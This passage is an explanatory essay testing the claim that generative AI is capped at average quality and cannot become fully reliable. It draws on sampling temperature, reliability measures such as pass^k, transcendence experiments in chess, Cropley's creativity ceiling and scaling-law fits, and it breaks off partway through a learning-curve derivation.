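# Diminishing returns in AI output quality, and whether averaging keeps models from perfect reliability

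## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Generative AI models are programs that learn from large collections of human-made text, images or video and produce new material of the same kind. The best known are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to a common argument, because these programs learn by imitation, their output must settle around the average of what they imitate, their improvement must slow as it nears that average, and they will never stop making occasional mistakes.

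The actor and director Ben Affleck made the argument to a mass audience in January 2026, on the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience*. He told Rogan that chatbots write badly because AI writing "by its nature" goes "to the mean, to the average", and it is "not reliable". Siegler's *My Boy's Wicked Smart on AI* reproduces the remarks at length, including his claim that progress is flattening. Affleck estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 was about 25 percent better than GPT-4 and cost about four times as much in electricity and data, but he named no measure for the 25 percent. He expected further gains, but only at great expense.

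The clip spread quickly. BroBible, an entertainment site, collected admiring posts, one of which called AI "a mediocrity machine". No Film School's *Ben Affleck and Matt Damon Tear Apart the Myth of AI Replacing Creatives* put the claim more strongly, saying that AI "cannot excel at anything". Siegler, a technology writer, mostly agreed with Affleck about the mean but thought he was too dismissive of the interesting things chatbots produce. Siegler took "not reliable" to refer to hallucinations, the plausible false statements that a model presents as fact.

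Affleck founded an AI film company, InterPositive, in 2022, and Netflix bought it in 2026 for a reported $587 million, according to *Ben Affleck says predictions that AI will wipe out jobs* (Fore, 2026). Bloomberg's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026) reports that InterPositive's software adjusts colours, adds effects and reframes shots in finished footage, but does not create films from scratch. Affleck therefore knows the tools at first hand, but he also had a commercial stake in the view that AI assists film-makers and doesn't replace them.

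The idea was not new. In August 2024, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in his New Yorker essay *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* that a program asked for a long story must fill in thousands of choices the user has not made. One way is to average other writers' choices, which Chiang equated with making the least interesting choices possible. Dubach makes a more sweeping argument in the blog essay *The Impossible Backhand*, calling the ceiling on AI quality "structural rather than temporary". Dubach gives three reasons: models produce the most probable continuation of a text, human raters reward familiar-sounding answers, and newer models learn partly from text that older models wrote.

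### How a language model learns and writes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, and at each point it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its calculations, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual score, cross-entropy loss, is the average negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. Over many passages, the model's probabilities move toward the training distribution, which is how often each kind of text occurs in the data. Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation used for training, which developers have tended to increase together.

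A model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* gives an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Given the words "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued the sentence with invented political history instead of answering, because in ordinary text a phrase like that often leads into more text about the person.

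Developers therefore add post-training, which is further training on examples of correctly followed instructions, on human preferences between answers, and on rewards for answers that people or automatic checks rate well. The Argument credits this stage with almost all of the intelligent behaviour that users see, and rejects the idea that chatbots are next-word predictors. A reader objected in a comment on the article that post-training merely shifts the distribution of predictions. Both are partly right, because a finished chatbot still writes one token at a time from a list of probabilities, but those probabilities no longer reflect how often people wrote each continuation. An argument about imitation that holds for a pretrained model may therefore fail for the chatbot built on it.

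After computing the probabilities, the system picks a token, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most probable one. Suppose that after "the cat sat on the" a model gives "mat" 60 percent, "sofa" 30 percent and "roof" 10 percent. At temperature 1 the system draws tokens in those proportions. At any other temperature T it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one. At 0.5 the three words get about 78, 20 and 2 percent; at 2 they get about 47, 33 and 19. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "mat" approaches 100 percent, and Dubach's statement that models generate the most probable continuation is accurate in that limit. At higher temperatures it describes only a tendency.

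Image and video generators work differently (many start from random noise and remove it step by step), but they also learn the distribution of their training data and sample from it.

### What "average" can mean

"Averaging" has at least three meanings in this debate, and a multiplication problem shows how much they can differ. If a hundred people multiply 17 by 24, sixty might write the correct answer, 408, while the other forty each make a different mistake.

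- The arithmetic mean of the answers might be 397, a number that nobody wrote.
- The most typical answer, or mode, is 408.
- The average skill of the group is 60 percent correct.

A program that printed the mean would always be wrong, while one that printed the mode would always be right, even though the people it learned from were right only 60 percent of the time. A program that drew answers in the proportions in which people gave them would also be right 60 percent of the time. The mode is always right in this example because the errors are scattered. If most people shared a misconception, the mode would be wrong.

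A computer can average two photographs pixel by pixel, usually into a blur, but film scripts have no arithmetic mean. Affleck's "mean" makes better sense as a complaint about the most typical output, prose made of expected choices, and Chiang's objection reads the same way. Dubach conflates the senses of "average" in writing, "Probable, by definition, means average." Probable output is typical, but whether it is also of middling quality depends on the task.

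A much-reported study by David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, uses "average" to refer to skill. Cropley put the creativity of language models at no more than 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which he called the level of "an average human" in a statement from the University of South Australia (2025). Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains the calculation. Cropley defines creativity as effectiveness multiplied by novelty. He takes probable words to be effective and improbable ones to be novel, and assumes that novelty falls linearly as effectiveness rises. If effectiveness is E, novelty is 1 − E, and their product, E(1 − E), is at most 0.25, reached when E is 0.5.

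The ceiling follows directly from the assumption that each gain in effectiveness reduces novelty by an equal amount. That assumption concerns single words, but a story made almost entirely of expected words can still have a plot that no reader predicted. Cropley separately translates the score of 0.25 into a level of human skill by matching it to a psychological scale of creative achievement. Descriptions of that level differ. The abstract of the paper, *The Cat Sat on the xxx?*, places the limit at the boundary between amateur and professional work, which is some way above an average person. The calculation also assumes that the system writes by simple sampling or by always taking the most likely token. James Lei, a chief executive quoted in Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?*, objected that creativity consists of producing many candidates and selecting among them,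 and a limit on a single draft does not establish a limit on what selection can achieve.

### What "tail" can mean

Talk of AI's remaining errors is similarly ambiguous. Statisticians call the thin ends of a distribution its tails, and people who say that models fail "in the tail" may mean any of three things.

Rare inputs are questions or situations that seldom occur in the training distribution, such as a point of medieval philology. Rare errors are failures in a small fraction of attempts, even on a common and easy question: a chatbot that adds two prices correctly 999 times and botches the sum once. The severity tail is the share of a model's errors that are very bad, such as an invented court ruling in a legal brief as opposed to a misspelled name. (Dubach also uses "tails" for outputs of unusual distinction. Those belong with the question of typical output, not with errors.)

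A model can improve on one of these without improving on another. It could learn a great deal of philology and still get one sum in a thousand wrong. The severity tail can even grow as a share of errors while the model gets safer. If total errors fall from 100 to 10 and grave errors fall from 5 to 2, users see fewer grave errors, but the grave share rises from 5 to 20 percent. Both the count and the share matter, and anyone quoting one should say which it is.

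### Measuring success over repeated attempts

Because a chatbot picks its words partly at random, it can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. Researchers use three measures to describe this inconsistency.

| Measure | Chance of success on | Value if each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently | At p = 0.9 and k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | one attempt | p | 90% |
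| pass@k | at least one of k attempts | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 99.9% |
| pass^k | all k attempts | p^k | 72.9% |

Pass@k suits work that a computer can check, such as programming, where one good answer among many bad ones is enough. It does not suit customer service, where the customer gets only one of the attempts. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating software tools), therefore introduced pass^k. According to *Claw-Eval* (2026), a wide gap between pass@k and pass^k indicates that a model can complete a task sometimes but not consistently. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) objects that many publications report only pass@1, too often from a single run. All three measures depend on settings as well as on the model. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) sampled eight answers per question at a temperature of 0.6. At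 a temperature near zero, the eight answers would have been almost identical, and the three measures would have been nearly equal.

Small error rates compound over repeated attempts. If errors are independent, a model that succeeds on 99 percent of attempts will succeed ten times in a row about 90 percent of the time (0.99^10) and a hundred times in a row about 37 percent of the time. To have a 99 percent chance of succeeding a hundred times in a row, it would have to fail only about once in ten thousand attempts. The same arithmetic applies to a job with a hundred steps if every step must succeed and mistakes aren't corrected along the way.

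That calculation depends heavily on independence. Suppose two models each average 99 percent on a set of a hundred tasks. The first has a 99 percent chance of success on every task, while the second always succeeds on 99 tasks and always fails the other. Their pass@1 is identical, but averaged over the tasks, pass^100 is about 37 percent for the first model and 99 percent for the second. Retrying will usually fix the first model's errors but never the second's. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, advise computing these measures for each task before averaging, because raising a pooled success rate to the power k generally gives a different quantity.

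The shortcut is misleading even for a single task. Suppose a model succeeds in nine of ten runs and we want to estimate pass^5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 126 of them exclude the failed run, so the unbiased estimate is 50 percent. Raising 0.9 to the fifth power gives 59 percent, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this method overestimates on average. They also warn that a perfect score in a finite test does not establish a success probability of one. A model that fails 3 percent of the time has nearly a 5 percent chance of completing a hundred runs without a failure, and ruling out an error rate of one in a thousand with similar confidence takes about three thousand runs without a failure. Success counts also don't measure how bad the failures are, which Milletarì and Kundu leave as a separate question.

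The two parts of Affleck's remark are in tension under these definitions. A system that always gave the most typical answer would be perfectly repeatable, so it would get any given question either always right or always wrong. Rare errors on easy questions occur only if something varies, either through random sampling or through small changes in the wording of the request. "Average" and "not reliable" are therefore separate complaints, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

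### The argument in four steps

Set out in order, the popular argument makes four claims, each open to a different kind of test.

1. *Models output averages.* Theory can show what imitation training rewards, and in which sense of "average". Studies of what models actually write or draw can show how typical the results are.
2. *An average limits quality.* This calls for comparisons between models and the people they learned from, and for experiments with methods that go beyond imitation, such as training on rewards or choosing among many answers.
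3. *Gains slow as models approach the limit.* Measurements across model sizes bear on this, as do repeated tests of successive released models. A slowing training score and a slowing improvement in useful work are different findings.
4. *A floor of rare errors therefore remains.* The evidence here includes mathematical proofs, some of which make certain errors unavoidable under stated assumptions, along with error counts across model sizes and records from systems in use. Perfect reliability, the standard the argument implies, is stricter than the one engineers use.

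The "therefore" in the last step makes each claim depend on the one before it, but the later claims could be true even if the earlier ones were false. Gains might slow because good data run short or computation grows expensive, even if averaging plays no part. A model might outperform everyone it learned from and still make rare errors.

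## When imitation produces an average

Whether a program trained to imitate produces an average depends on how its developers score its predictions during training and how they turn the finished model's predictions into output.

### Squared error and cross-entropy

Suppose many photographs match the same caption, and one pixel is black (0) in half of them and white (1) in the rest. A developer trains a program to output one number for the pixel and scores it by squared error, the square of the difference between the output and the true value. If the program outputs c, its average squared error is ½c² + ½(1 − c)². This is smallest at c = ½, where it equals 0.25, compared with 0.5 for pure black or pure white. The best program under this score therefore outputs mid-grey, although the pixel is not grey in any of the photographs. In general, the output that minimises average squared error is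 the arithmetic mean of the possible values, weighted by how often each occurs.

Under cross-entropy, the program outputs a probability for each colour. If it gives white a probability of q, its average loss is −½ log q − ½ log(1 − q), which is also smallest at q = ½. This is the same number as before, but it now means that the pixel is white half the time, so a system that samples from this prediction draws black or white and never grey.

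Developers pretrain language models with cross-entropy, which favours reproducing each phrase at its natural frequency rather than blending everyone's writing together. *Galton's Law of Mediocrity* (2025), on language models in advertising, argues for a subtler kind of averaging, in which models favour frequent patterns and suppress rare ones because training maximises the likelihood of the next token. But cross-entropy penalises this suppression. If an unusual phrase follows a certain sentence 1 percent of the time, a model that gives it a probability of 0.1 percent has a higher average loss than one that gives it 1 percent, and a model that gives it zero probability has an infinite loss the first time the phrase appears. Real models can still miss the natural frequencies, and post-training can move them away from those frequencies.

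Image generators that work by removing noise look like an exception, because developers usually train them with squared error. *A Process-centric Analysis of Modern Generative AI As Computational Creativity* (Ventura, 2026) describes how the system predicts the remaining noise at each step and subtracts it. At the first step, the best prediction is close to an average of all the matching images. But the random starting values are slightly closer to some images than to others, and each step moves them further toward those images. The average covers fewer possibilities each time, until a pixel that could have been black or white becomes one or the other.

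### Sampling and the mode

Suppose that 40 percent of players find the best move in a chess position, while the other 60 percent split evenly among six worse moves. A model that has learned these proportions and samples from them plays the best move 40 percent of the time, while a system that always picks the most common move plays it every time. In a second position, 40 percent again find the best move, but 55 percent make the same mistake and 5 percent play something else. Sampling still finds the best move 40 percent of the time, but always picking the most common move now never does. The table gives the chance of the best move at several temperatures.

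| Temperature | Mistakes scattered | 55% share one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 34% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 22% |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

The players are equally good in both positions, but lowering the temperature helps in the first because their mistakes differ, and hurts in the second because they make the same mistake.

Open-ended writing usually has no best move, and the most probable text is also atypical. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable single sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads, but a real run contains about sixty heads and almost never a hundred. Text in which every word is the most likely one is odd in the same way, because people sometimes use unlikely words. A well-fitted model that samples at temperature 1 uses unlikely words about as often as people do, and lowering the temperature removes them. Cross-entropy therefore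 doesn't require the predictable prose that Affleck complained about, which can come from the temperature setting or from post-training.

### A theorem about outperforming the data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model can do better than the people it imitates. They call everyone who contributed training data an "expert", however weak, and say a model transcends the experts when it earns a higher average reward than the best of them. In their idealised setting, each of k experts has some probability of giving each possible answer, each expert is equally likely to be asked any question, and the learner has unlimited data and can represent any pattern.

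Under those conditions, the model that minimises cross-entropy gives each answer y to a question x the average of the experts' probabilities:

f(y | x) = [f₁(y | x) + f₂(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)] / k

The expected reward of this mixture is the average of the experts' expected rewards, so a model that samples at temperature 1 never outperforms the best expert. This gives the popular argument mathematical support as a claim about average skill, since such a model does as well, on average, as the people it learned from.

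Low temperature changes the result. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model outperforms every expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if the mode of the mixture does. Picking the mode amounts to a vote in which the answer with the most combined probability wins, and they prove that this vote succeeds in two kinds of case.

In the simpler case, a single expert gives an optimal answer most of the time and otherwise answers at random. The other case has several specialists. Suppose two chess players face positions that each offer ten moves, one of them best. One player is perfect in openings and moves at random in endgames, and the other does the reverse. Over an equal mix of positions, each finds the best move 55 percent of the time. Averaging the two players' move probabilities gives the best move a probability of 55 percent in every position and each other move 5 percent.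 Sampling from this average only matches the players' 55 percent, but always choosing the most probable move is right every time. Outperforming both players requires test questions from at least two specialities, since nobody can outperform a perfect opening player on openings alone.

A vote can pick the right answer even when every voter is usually wrong. *Transcendence* (Zhang and Malach, 2024), a blog post about the same work, illustrates this with two experts who err in different directions. For example, if each expert plays the best move 45 percent of the time and a different bad move 55 percent of the time, the mixture gives the best move 45 percent and each bad move 27.5 percent, so the most common move is the best one. All of these examples depend on errors that differ from person to person. If the experts share a mistake, as in the second chess position above, a model sampled at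 low temperature makes that mistake consistently.

### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three models with 50 million parameters each on games from Lichess, a free online chess server. The models received each game as a string of characters recording the moves and the result, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The first model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second on games by players up to 1300, and the third on games by players up to 1500, about the rating of an average player. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, 100 at each of three strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move within five tries.

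At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always picks its most likely output, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. (Elsewhere, the paper gives about 1450 for the first model.) They exceeded the limits of their data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed its limit at any temperature.

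Zhang and colleagues also examined the source of the improvement, using 100 games played by the weakest-trained model. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 increased how often it chose Stockfish's preferred move from about 23 percent to about 30 percent. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This pattern fits the idea that a lower temperature helps by removing blunders. A weak player often plays reasonably until making one bad mistake that most other weak players would have avoided at that moment.

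They attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity in the data. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. The weaker player's games largely lack the stronger player's knowledge, so voting cannot recover it. In support, they found that players' moves in common positions varied less in the 1500 data than in the 1300 data, and less in the 1300 data than in the 1000 data.

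The explanation is plausible but not established. There are only three datasets, and the measurement covers only positions that recur often, mainly openings and endgames. It also shows how much moves vary, but not whether the mistakes among them are the same. Limits on the models, which the theorem assumes a learner doesn't have, could produce the same ratings. All three models were small and played without seeing a board, and none was rated far above 1500.

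Other systems provide some support. Zhang and Malach report that Maia 1, an earlier chess model that imitates players rated 1100 to 1200, plays at about 1500. Zhang and colleagues also found that several language models scored higher on questions about Wikipedia passages at lower temperatures. This shows that removing noise helps, but it isn't evidence of transcendence, because they did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text. They also do not treat their chess result as evidence of new ideas. Voting removes errors but can't supply a move that nobody would have considered.

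### Specialists and combined knowledge

The theorem assumes that everyone is equally likely to answer any given question. Real writing isn't like that, because lawyers write most of the text about law. A year earlier, Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, had included this among five mechanisms by which an imitator could do better than the people it imitates:

- *Noise.* Individual errors partly cancel. If the true value is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130, their mean is off by 5, though they were off by 20 and 30. For estimates of quantities, even the arithmetic mean tends to be better than a typical person's answer.
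- *Specialisation.* People mostly write about what they know, so a model that predicts the usual answer to a question about insects will sound like an entomologist.
- *Interpolation.* A model can combine facts that no one person has. Suppose a machine's output is 10 with both its switches on. One person has seen it fall to 4 with the first switch off, and another has seen it fall to 8 with the second off. If the effects simply add up, their combined records imply an output of 2 with both off, which neither person could have known.
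- *Priors.* A model may generalise from the same observations in a different and better way. Cunningham imagines one trained on astronomers' records that predicts a cycle no astronomer has noticed.
- *Tacit knowledge.* People can recognise a persuasive text or a beautiful picture without being able to make one. A model that predicts their judgments can guide a search for work they would rate highly, although this is already a step from imitation towards training by reward.

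Cunningham distinguishes between outperforming the best single person across a set of questions and outperforming the best person on each question. Noise reduction and specialisation can achieve the first, but the second needs one of the other three mechanisms. In 2023, Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model outperforming people through better priors.

In his mathematical model, imitation can also do worse. If people write down only some of what they have observed, the imitator will usually know less than they do. He conjectures that if they write as freely about subjects they don't understand as about those they do, the imitator will learn the average of their beliefs and do worse than each specialist in that specialist's own field. So imitation can cause a harmful kind of averaging, depending on who writes about what.

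According to *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a sampled imitator can outperform both of two experts only if the expert who is better on a question also tends to write more about it. Formally, let r(a) and r(b) be the rewards of experts a and b on a question, and let g(a) and g(b) be the probabilities that each is the source of a text on it. The average of [r(a) − r(b)] × [g(a) − g(b)] over the test questions must be positive.

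Suppose a lawyer answers 90 percent of legal questions and 30 percent of medical ones correctly, and a doctor does the reverse. On an equal mix of questions, each scores 60 percent. If each writes 90 percent of the text in their own field, a model trained on that text and sampled at temperature 1 gets 84 percent right, because 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30 = 84. If they write equally about both fields, it gets 60 percent. If each writes 10 percent of the text in their own field, it gets 36 percent, which is worse than either of them. In the first case, the model beats both experts without a low temperature, so the claim that a model can't outperform the best expert at temperature 1 depends on everyone being equally likely to answer.

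Abreu and colleagues tested three of these routes on a network of facts about fictional people and places, which could not have appeared in the models' pretraining data. Each simulated expert wrote short paragraphs based on its own set of correct and incorrect beliefs, and the researchers trained small language models on these paragraphs.

The noise test used experts whose errors were independent. Even when each of 100 experts was right about only 20 percent of the facts, a model that always gave its most likely answer got more than 80 percent of questions right. When it sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed near that of a single expert. In the specialisation test, each expert knew 1 or 10 percent of all the facts, mostly within particular fields. With enough experts who mostly kept to their own fields, accuracy was close to 100 percent.

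Combining knowledge was harder. The test questions required two facts from different experts, like "Where was the director of this film born?" After training on 80,000 examples that each lay within one expert's knowledge, the model answered 34 percent of the new combinations correctly, compared with 20 percent for simple statistical shortcuts. More varied phrasing in the training text raised accuracy to 37 percent, and letting the model write out the intermediate fact first raised it to over 60 percent.

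These experiments show that imitation can produce each effect when the data have the right structure, but they don't show how much real text has that structure. In the noise test, the researchers made the errors independent, whereas people copy mistakes from one another. In the combination test, the experts made no errors. The researchers' framework also doesn't cover the discovery of skills that none of the sources had.

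Nearly all of this theory treats a question and its answer as a single step. Cunningham notes that when a program writes at length, an early mistake can lead it into a situation that is rare in its training data, where its next prediction is worse. These errors can compound, so an imitator can perform worse than the people it learned from even if it does no averaging.

### Cropley's ceiling of 0.25

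Cropley's argument instead concerns creativity and purports to set a numerical limit. His ceiling of 0.25 is the highest value of E(1 − E), where E is a word's effectiveness and 1 − E its supposed novelty. Dolan illustrates the trade-off with "The cat sat on the", from the paper's title. After those words, "mat" is probable, so it is effective but expected, while "growling cloud" is improbable, so it is novel but makes little sense. Cropley also cites studies in which AI-written stories and solutions ranked at about the 40th to 50th percentile of human work.

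The algebra is correct, but the maximum depends on the shape of the trade-off. If novelty were 1 − E², it would still fall as effectiveness rose, but the maximum would be about 0.38. If it were (1 − E)², the maximum would be about 0.15. The cat example gives no reason to prefer one curve over another, and the comparison with professionals depends on having the right maximum. Dolan lists the assumption of a straight line among the argument's limitations.

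Ratings of actual ideas suggest a looser relation. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) found a correlation of −0.49 between the originality and usefulness of responses on a standard creativity test, which involves naming unusual uses for everyday objects. If novelty were exactly one minus effectiveness, the correlation would be −1. Noise in the ratings would weaken any correlation, so the true relation may be somewhat tighter. Cropley is right that there is a trade-off, but many ideas score higher or lower on both than a strict opposition would allow.

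A more serious problem is that the formula needs only a word's probability, and words written by people have probabilities too, so every word of a great poem would also score at most 0.25. The University of South Australia quotes Cropley as saying that a skilled writer can occasionally produce something both original and effective and that a language model "never will". That comparison judges people by their finished work and models by the probabilities of their words, so the same line would get different scores depending on whether a poet or a model wrote it.

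The arithmetic also fails when the formula is applied to whole works instead of single words. If each word of a thousand-word story has a probability of one half, the whole story has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰¹. By the formula, the story is then almost perfectly novel and almost perfectly ineffective, and its creativity is practically zero. The formula gives nearly the same result for almost any other text of that length, good or bad.

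Two studies have compared how improbable wording is with how creative people judge it to be. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to read passages of New Yorker fiction and passages by language models, and to mark whether individual expressions made sense, fitted the context and seemed novel. The researchers counted an expression as creative if it met all three standards, and estimated its improbability from trillions of words of training text. More improbable expressions were more likely to be creative, but only about 9 percent of the most improbable quarter qualified. About a quarter of the creative expressions were more probable than average, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers."

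Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, compared whole texts by perplexity, a measure of how improbable their words are on average. Film and story plots by people, which the researchers had labelled as the creative ones, averaged 7.0, and plots by language models averaged 7.4. Unconventional solutions to practical problems scored 14.0 and conventional ones 14.1. Accepted research papers scored 8.6 and rejected ones 8.5. The scores overlapped heavily in all three fields. The labels are rough, since an accepted paper isn't always more creative than a rejected one, but the comparison gives no evidence that improbable words make a work novel.

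A measure of novelty based on probability can also count an approach as new when an agent has already tried it and forgotten. Once the record of the first attempt is lost from the agent's limited working memory, the approach looks surprising again. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), a study of AI agents working on machine-learning problems, rejected such a measure for this reason.

Another definition removes the conflict between surprise and fit. *Calibrated Surprise* (2026) equates creative quality with mutual information, which is how much knowing the constraints of the work reduces uncertainty about a choice. Suppose a certain closing word would be a one-in-a-thousand choice in general, but an even chance given everything that has happened in the story. The word is both surprising and apt, because the story has made it 500 times more likely. The definition shows that the ceiling comes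 from Cropley's definition of novelty, not from next-word prediction as such. It doesn't show that models write such endings, and the paper's computed evidence covers only 20 pairs of texts.

The critics quoted by Live Science mostly run marketing, publishing or consulting businesses, some of which sell AI services. Iliya Rybchin, who founded an AI consulting firm, called the ceiling a "math error" and argued that if creativity means connecting dots, "the entity with the most dots wins". That doesn't follow either, because having more material to combine doesn't guarantee choosing good combinations. Alesha Brown, a publisher, thought that AI lacks the personal stakes behind human art, but considered this a point about agency and depth, not an "ironclad mathematical proof".

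Although the proof fails, some evidence suggests that current models do write less creatively than people. In a small follow-up with five passages from each model, Saakyan and colleagues found that the odds of an expression being creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for the human authors. They also found a version of Cropley's trade-off in the text of two open models, where more improbable expressions fitted their context less well. The effect was stronger in the larger and newer model, and they saw no sign of it in the human writing. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) found that only 0.28 percent of language models' responses reached the top tenth of human creativity scores, though a strict ceiling at the average would allow none.

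Training may account for part of the gap. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) found that smaller model families often scored highest on a test that rewards novelty within a given context, while more advanced families gave more appropriate but less novel answers. The paper suggests that training and alignment (adjusting models to behave as their developers intend) may cause this shift. If so, developers could reverse it, which they could not do if the limit were built into next-word prediction.

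### What follows from the objective

Of the senses of "average" in this debate, only average skill follows from cross-entropy training. It follows when the model fits its data perfectly, the system samples at temperature 1, and everyone who contributed to the data is equally likely to answer any given question. Even then, the skill level depends on whose work is in the data, so a perfect imitator of grandmasters would play like an average grandmaster. Training on squared error produces the arithmetic mean, and sampling at a low temperature produces the mode, though whoever runs the model can change the temperature. Chatbots also go through post-training, which the theorem doesn't cover.

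If people get one sum in a thousand wrong, a model that imitates them perfectly and samples at temperature 1 will also get one in a thousand wrong, however much data it has. Lowering the temperature removes these errors on questions where the most common answer is right, but makes them permanent where the most common answer is wrong. How many questions fall into each group depends on what people have written, so it can't be derived from the training objective alone.

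## Why gains slow with scale, and why small gains can still matter

The theory of imitation describes a model that fits its data perfectly. Real models fit theirs imperfectly, and the gap shrinks more slowly as the models grow. Researchers measure this by pretraining many models of different sizes, recording each one's cross-entropy loss, and fitting a curve to the results.

### The scaling law for loss

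The usual formula for the curve is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers estimate the other five quantities from the results. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain however large the model and its training data became. The second and third terms are the extra loss due to the model's limited size and limited training, respectively.

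Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed this formula after training more than 400 models. They used the findings to build a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla, which gave the law its usual name. Their published estimate was

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found two mistakes in it. The fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had noticeably shifted the predictions. They recovered 240 of the original results from a published graph and obtained

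L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

For Chinchilla, which trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives a loss of about 1.97. The model's limited size contributes about 0.08 of this, and its limited training data contributes slightly less. The remaining 92 percent is irreducible.

Because these exponents are small, further gains take much more computation. Multiplying the parameters by m divides the size term by m^0.34, so halving that term takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 8, times the parameters, and cutting it tenfold takes nearly 900 times. The data term has to fall too, and training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. Under the corrected fit, halving both terms takes about 49 times the computation, and cutting both tenfold takes about 400,000 times. Starting from Chinchilla, the first 49-fold increase would lower the loss by about 0.08, and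 the second by only about 0.04.

The best recent fit changes the formula itself. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, add one more exponent, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla law. When k is less than 1, extra parameters help more if the data also grow. Videau and colleagues fitted both formulas to smaller training runs and used them to predict larger ones. In their own set of runs, the formula with k reduced the average error for the three largest from 5.2 to 0.7 percent. In an older set, it reduced the error for the largest runs only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent.

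The new formula also changes the estimate of how many parameters are needed to reduce the loss. In Videau and colleagues' own runs, α was 0.73 and k was 0.31. With plentiful data, the reducible loss then falls as the number of parameters to the power of about −0.23, so halving it takes about 21 times the parameters instead of 8. There is also more loss to remove, because the estimated floor drops from 1.75 to 1.14 in these runs and from 0.45 to 0.03 in the older set. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that there is no floor. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data cannot distinguish a constant floor from a term that falls very slowly.

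Forecasts far beyond the data are therefore uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of runs, then searched for other constants that matched the same data at least as well. When they extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data, the estimates of the computation needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Some of that spread reflects poor fitting, since the standard procedure's fitting error was 2 to 180 percent above the minimum. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the Chinchilla formula's predictions got worse as the gap between small and large runs widened.

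The slowdown is well established within the range researchers have tested. They haven't established where the floor is, so the curves don't show how close today's models are to it.

### What the floor means

Suppose p is the true probability of each possible next token in some context, and q is the probability that the model gives it. The model's average loss in that context splits into two parts:

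−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The first part, the entropy, depends only on the data. The second is zero only if q equals p for every token, so a model reaches the floor only by matching the training distribution in every context.

Cross-entropy penalises a model for suppressing rare words, so a model with the lowest possible loss would use them as often as people do. A falling loss means that models are matching the variety of their data more closely, although people often take slowing gains as a sign that models are approaching the average of that data.

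Loss is also different from success at a task. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model with four times the parameters that had used the same amount of computation. On a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's loss was only about 4 percent lower. On MMLU, a test of exam questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6 percent correctly and Gopher 60.0 percent. Yet Chinchilla did worse in four subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. (Some of the difference in loss may be spurious, because Chinchilla had trained on more text and could have seen more of the test material.)

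One reason for the mismatch is that most of the average loss comes from tokens that are hard to predict. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, examined about ten million tokens and found that a loss near zero was by far the most common result, but that tokens with a much higher loss made up most of the average. A character's name in a story may be hard to predict without mattering much, while a single wrong digit can ruin a calculation and barely change the average loss.

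### Why rare cases slow learning

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, showed how rare cases can produce such curves, using a learner that only memorises. It sees items one at a time, each with its correct label, and later gives the right label for any item it has already seen. It makes an error only when an item is new. If item i turns up with probability θᵢ, the chance of an error after n examples is

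Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)^n

since the item must have been absent from all n examples and then turn up next.

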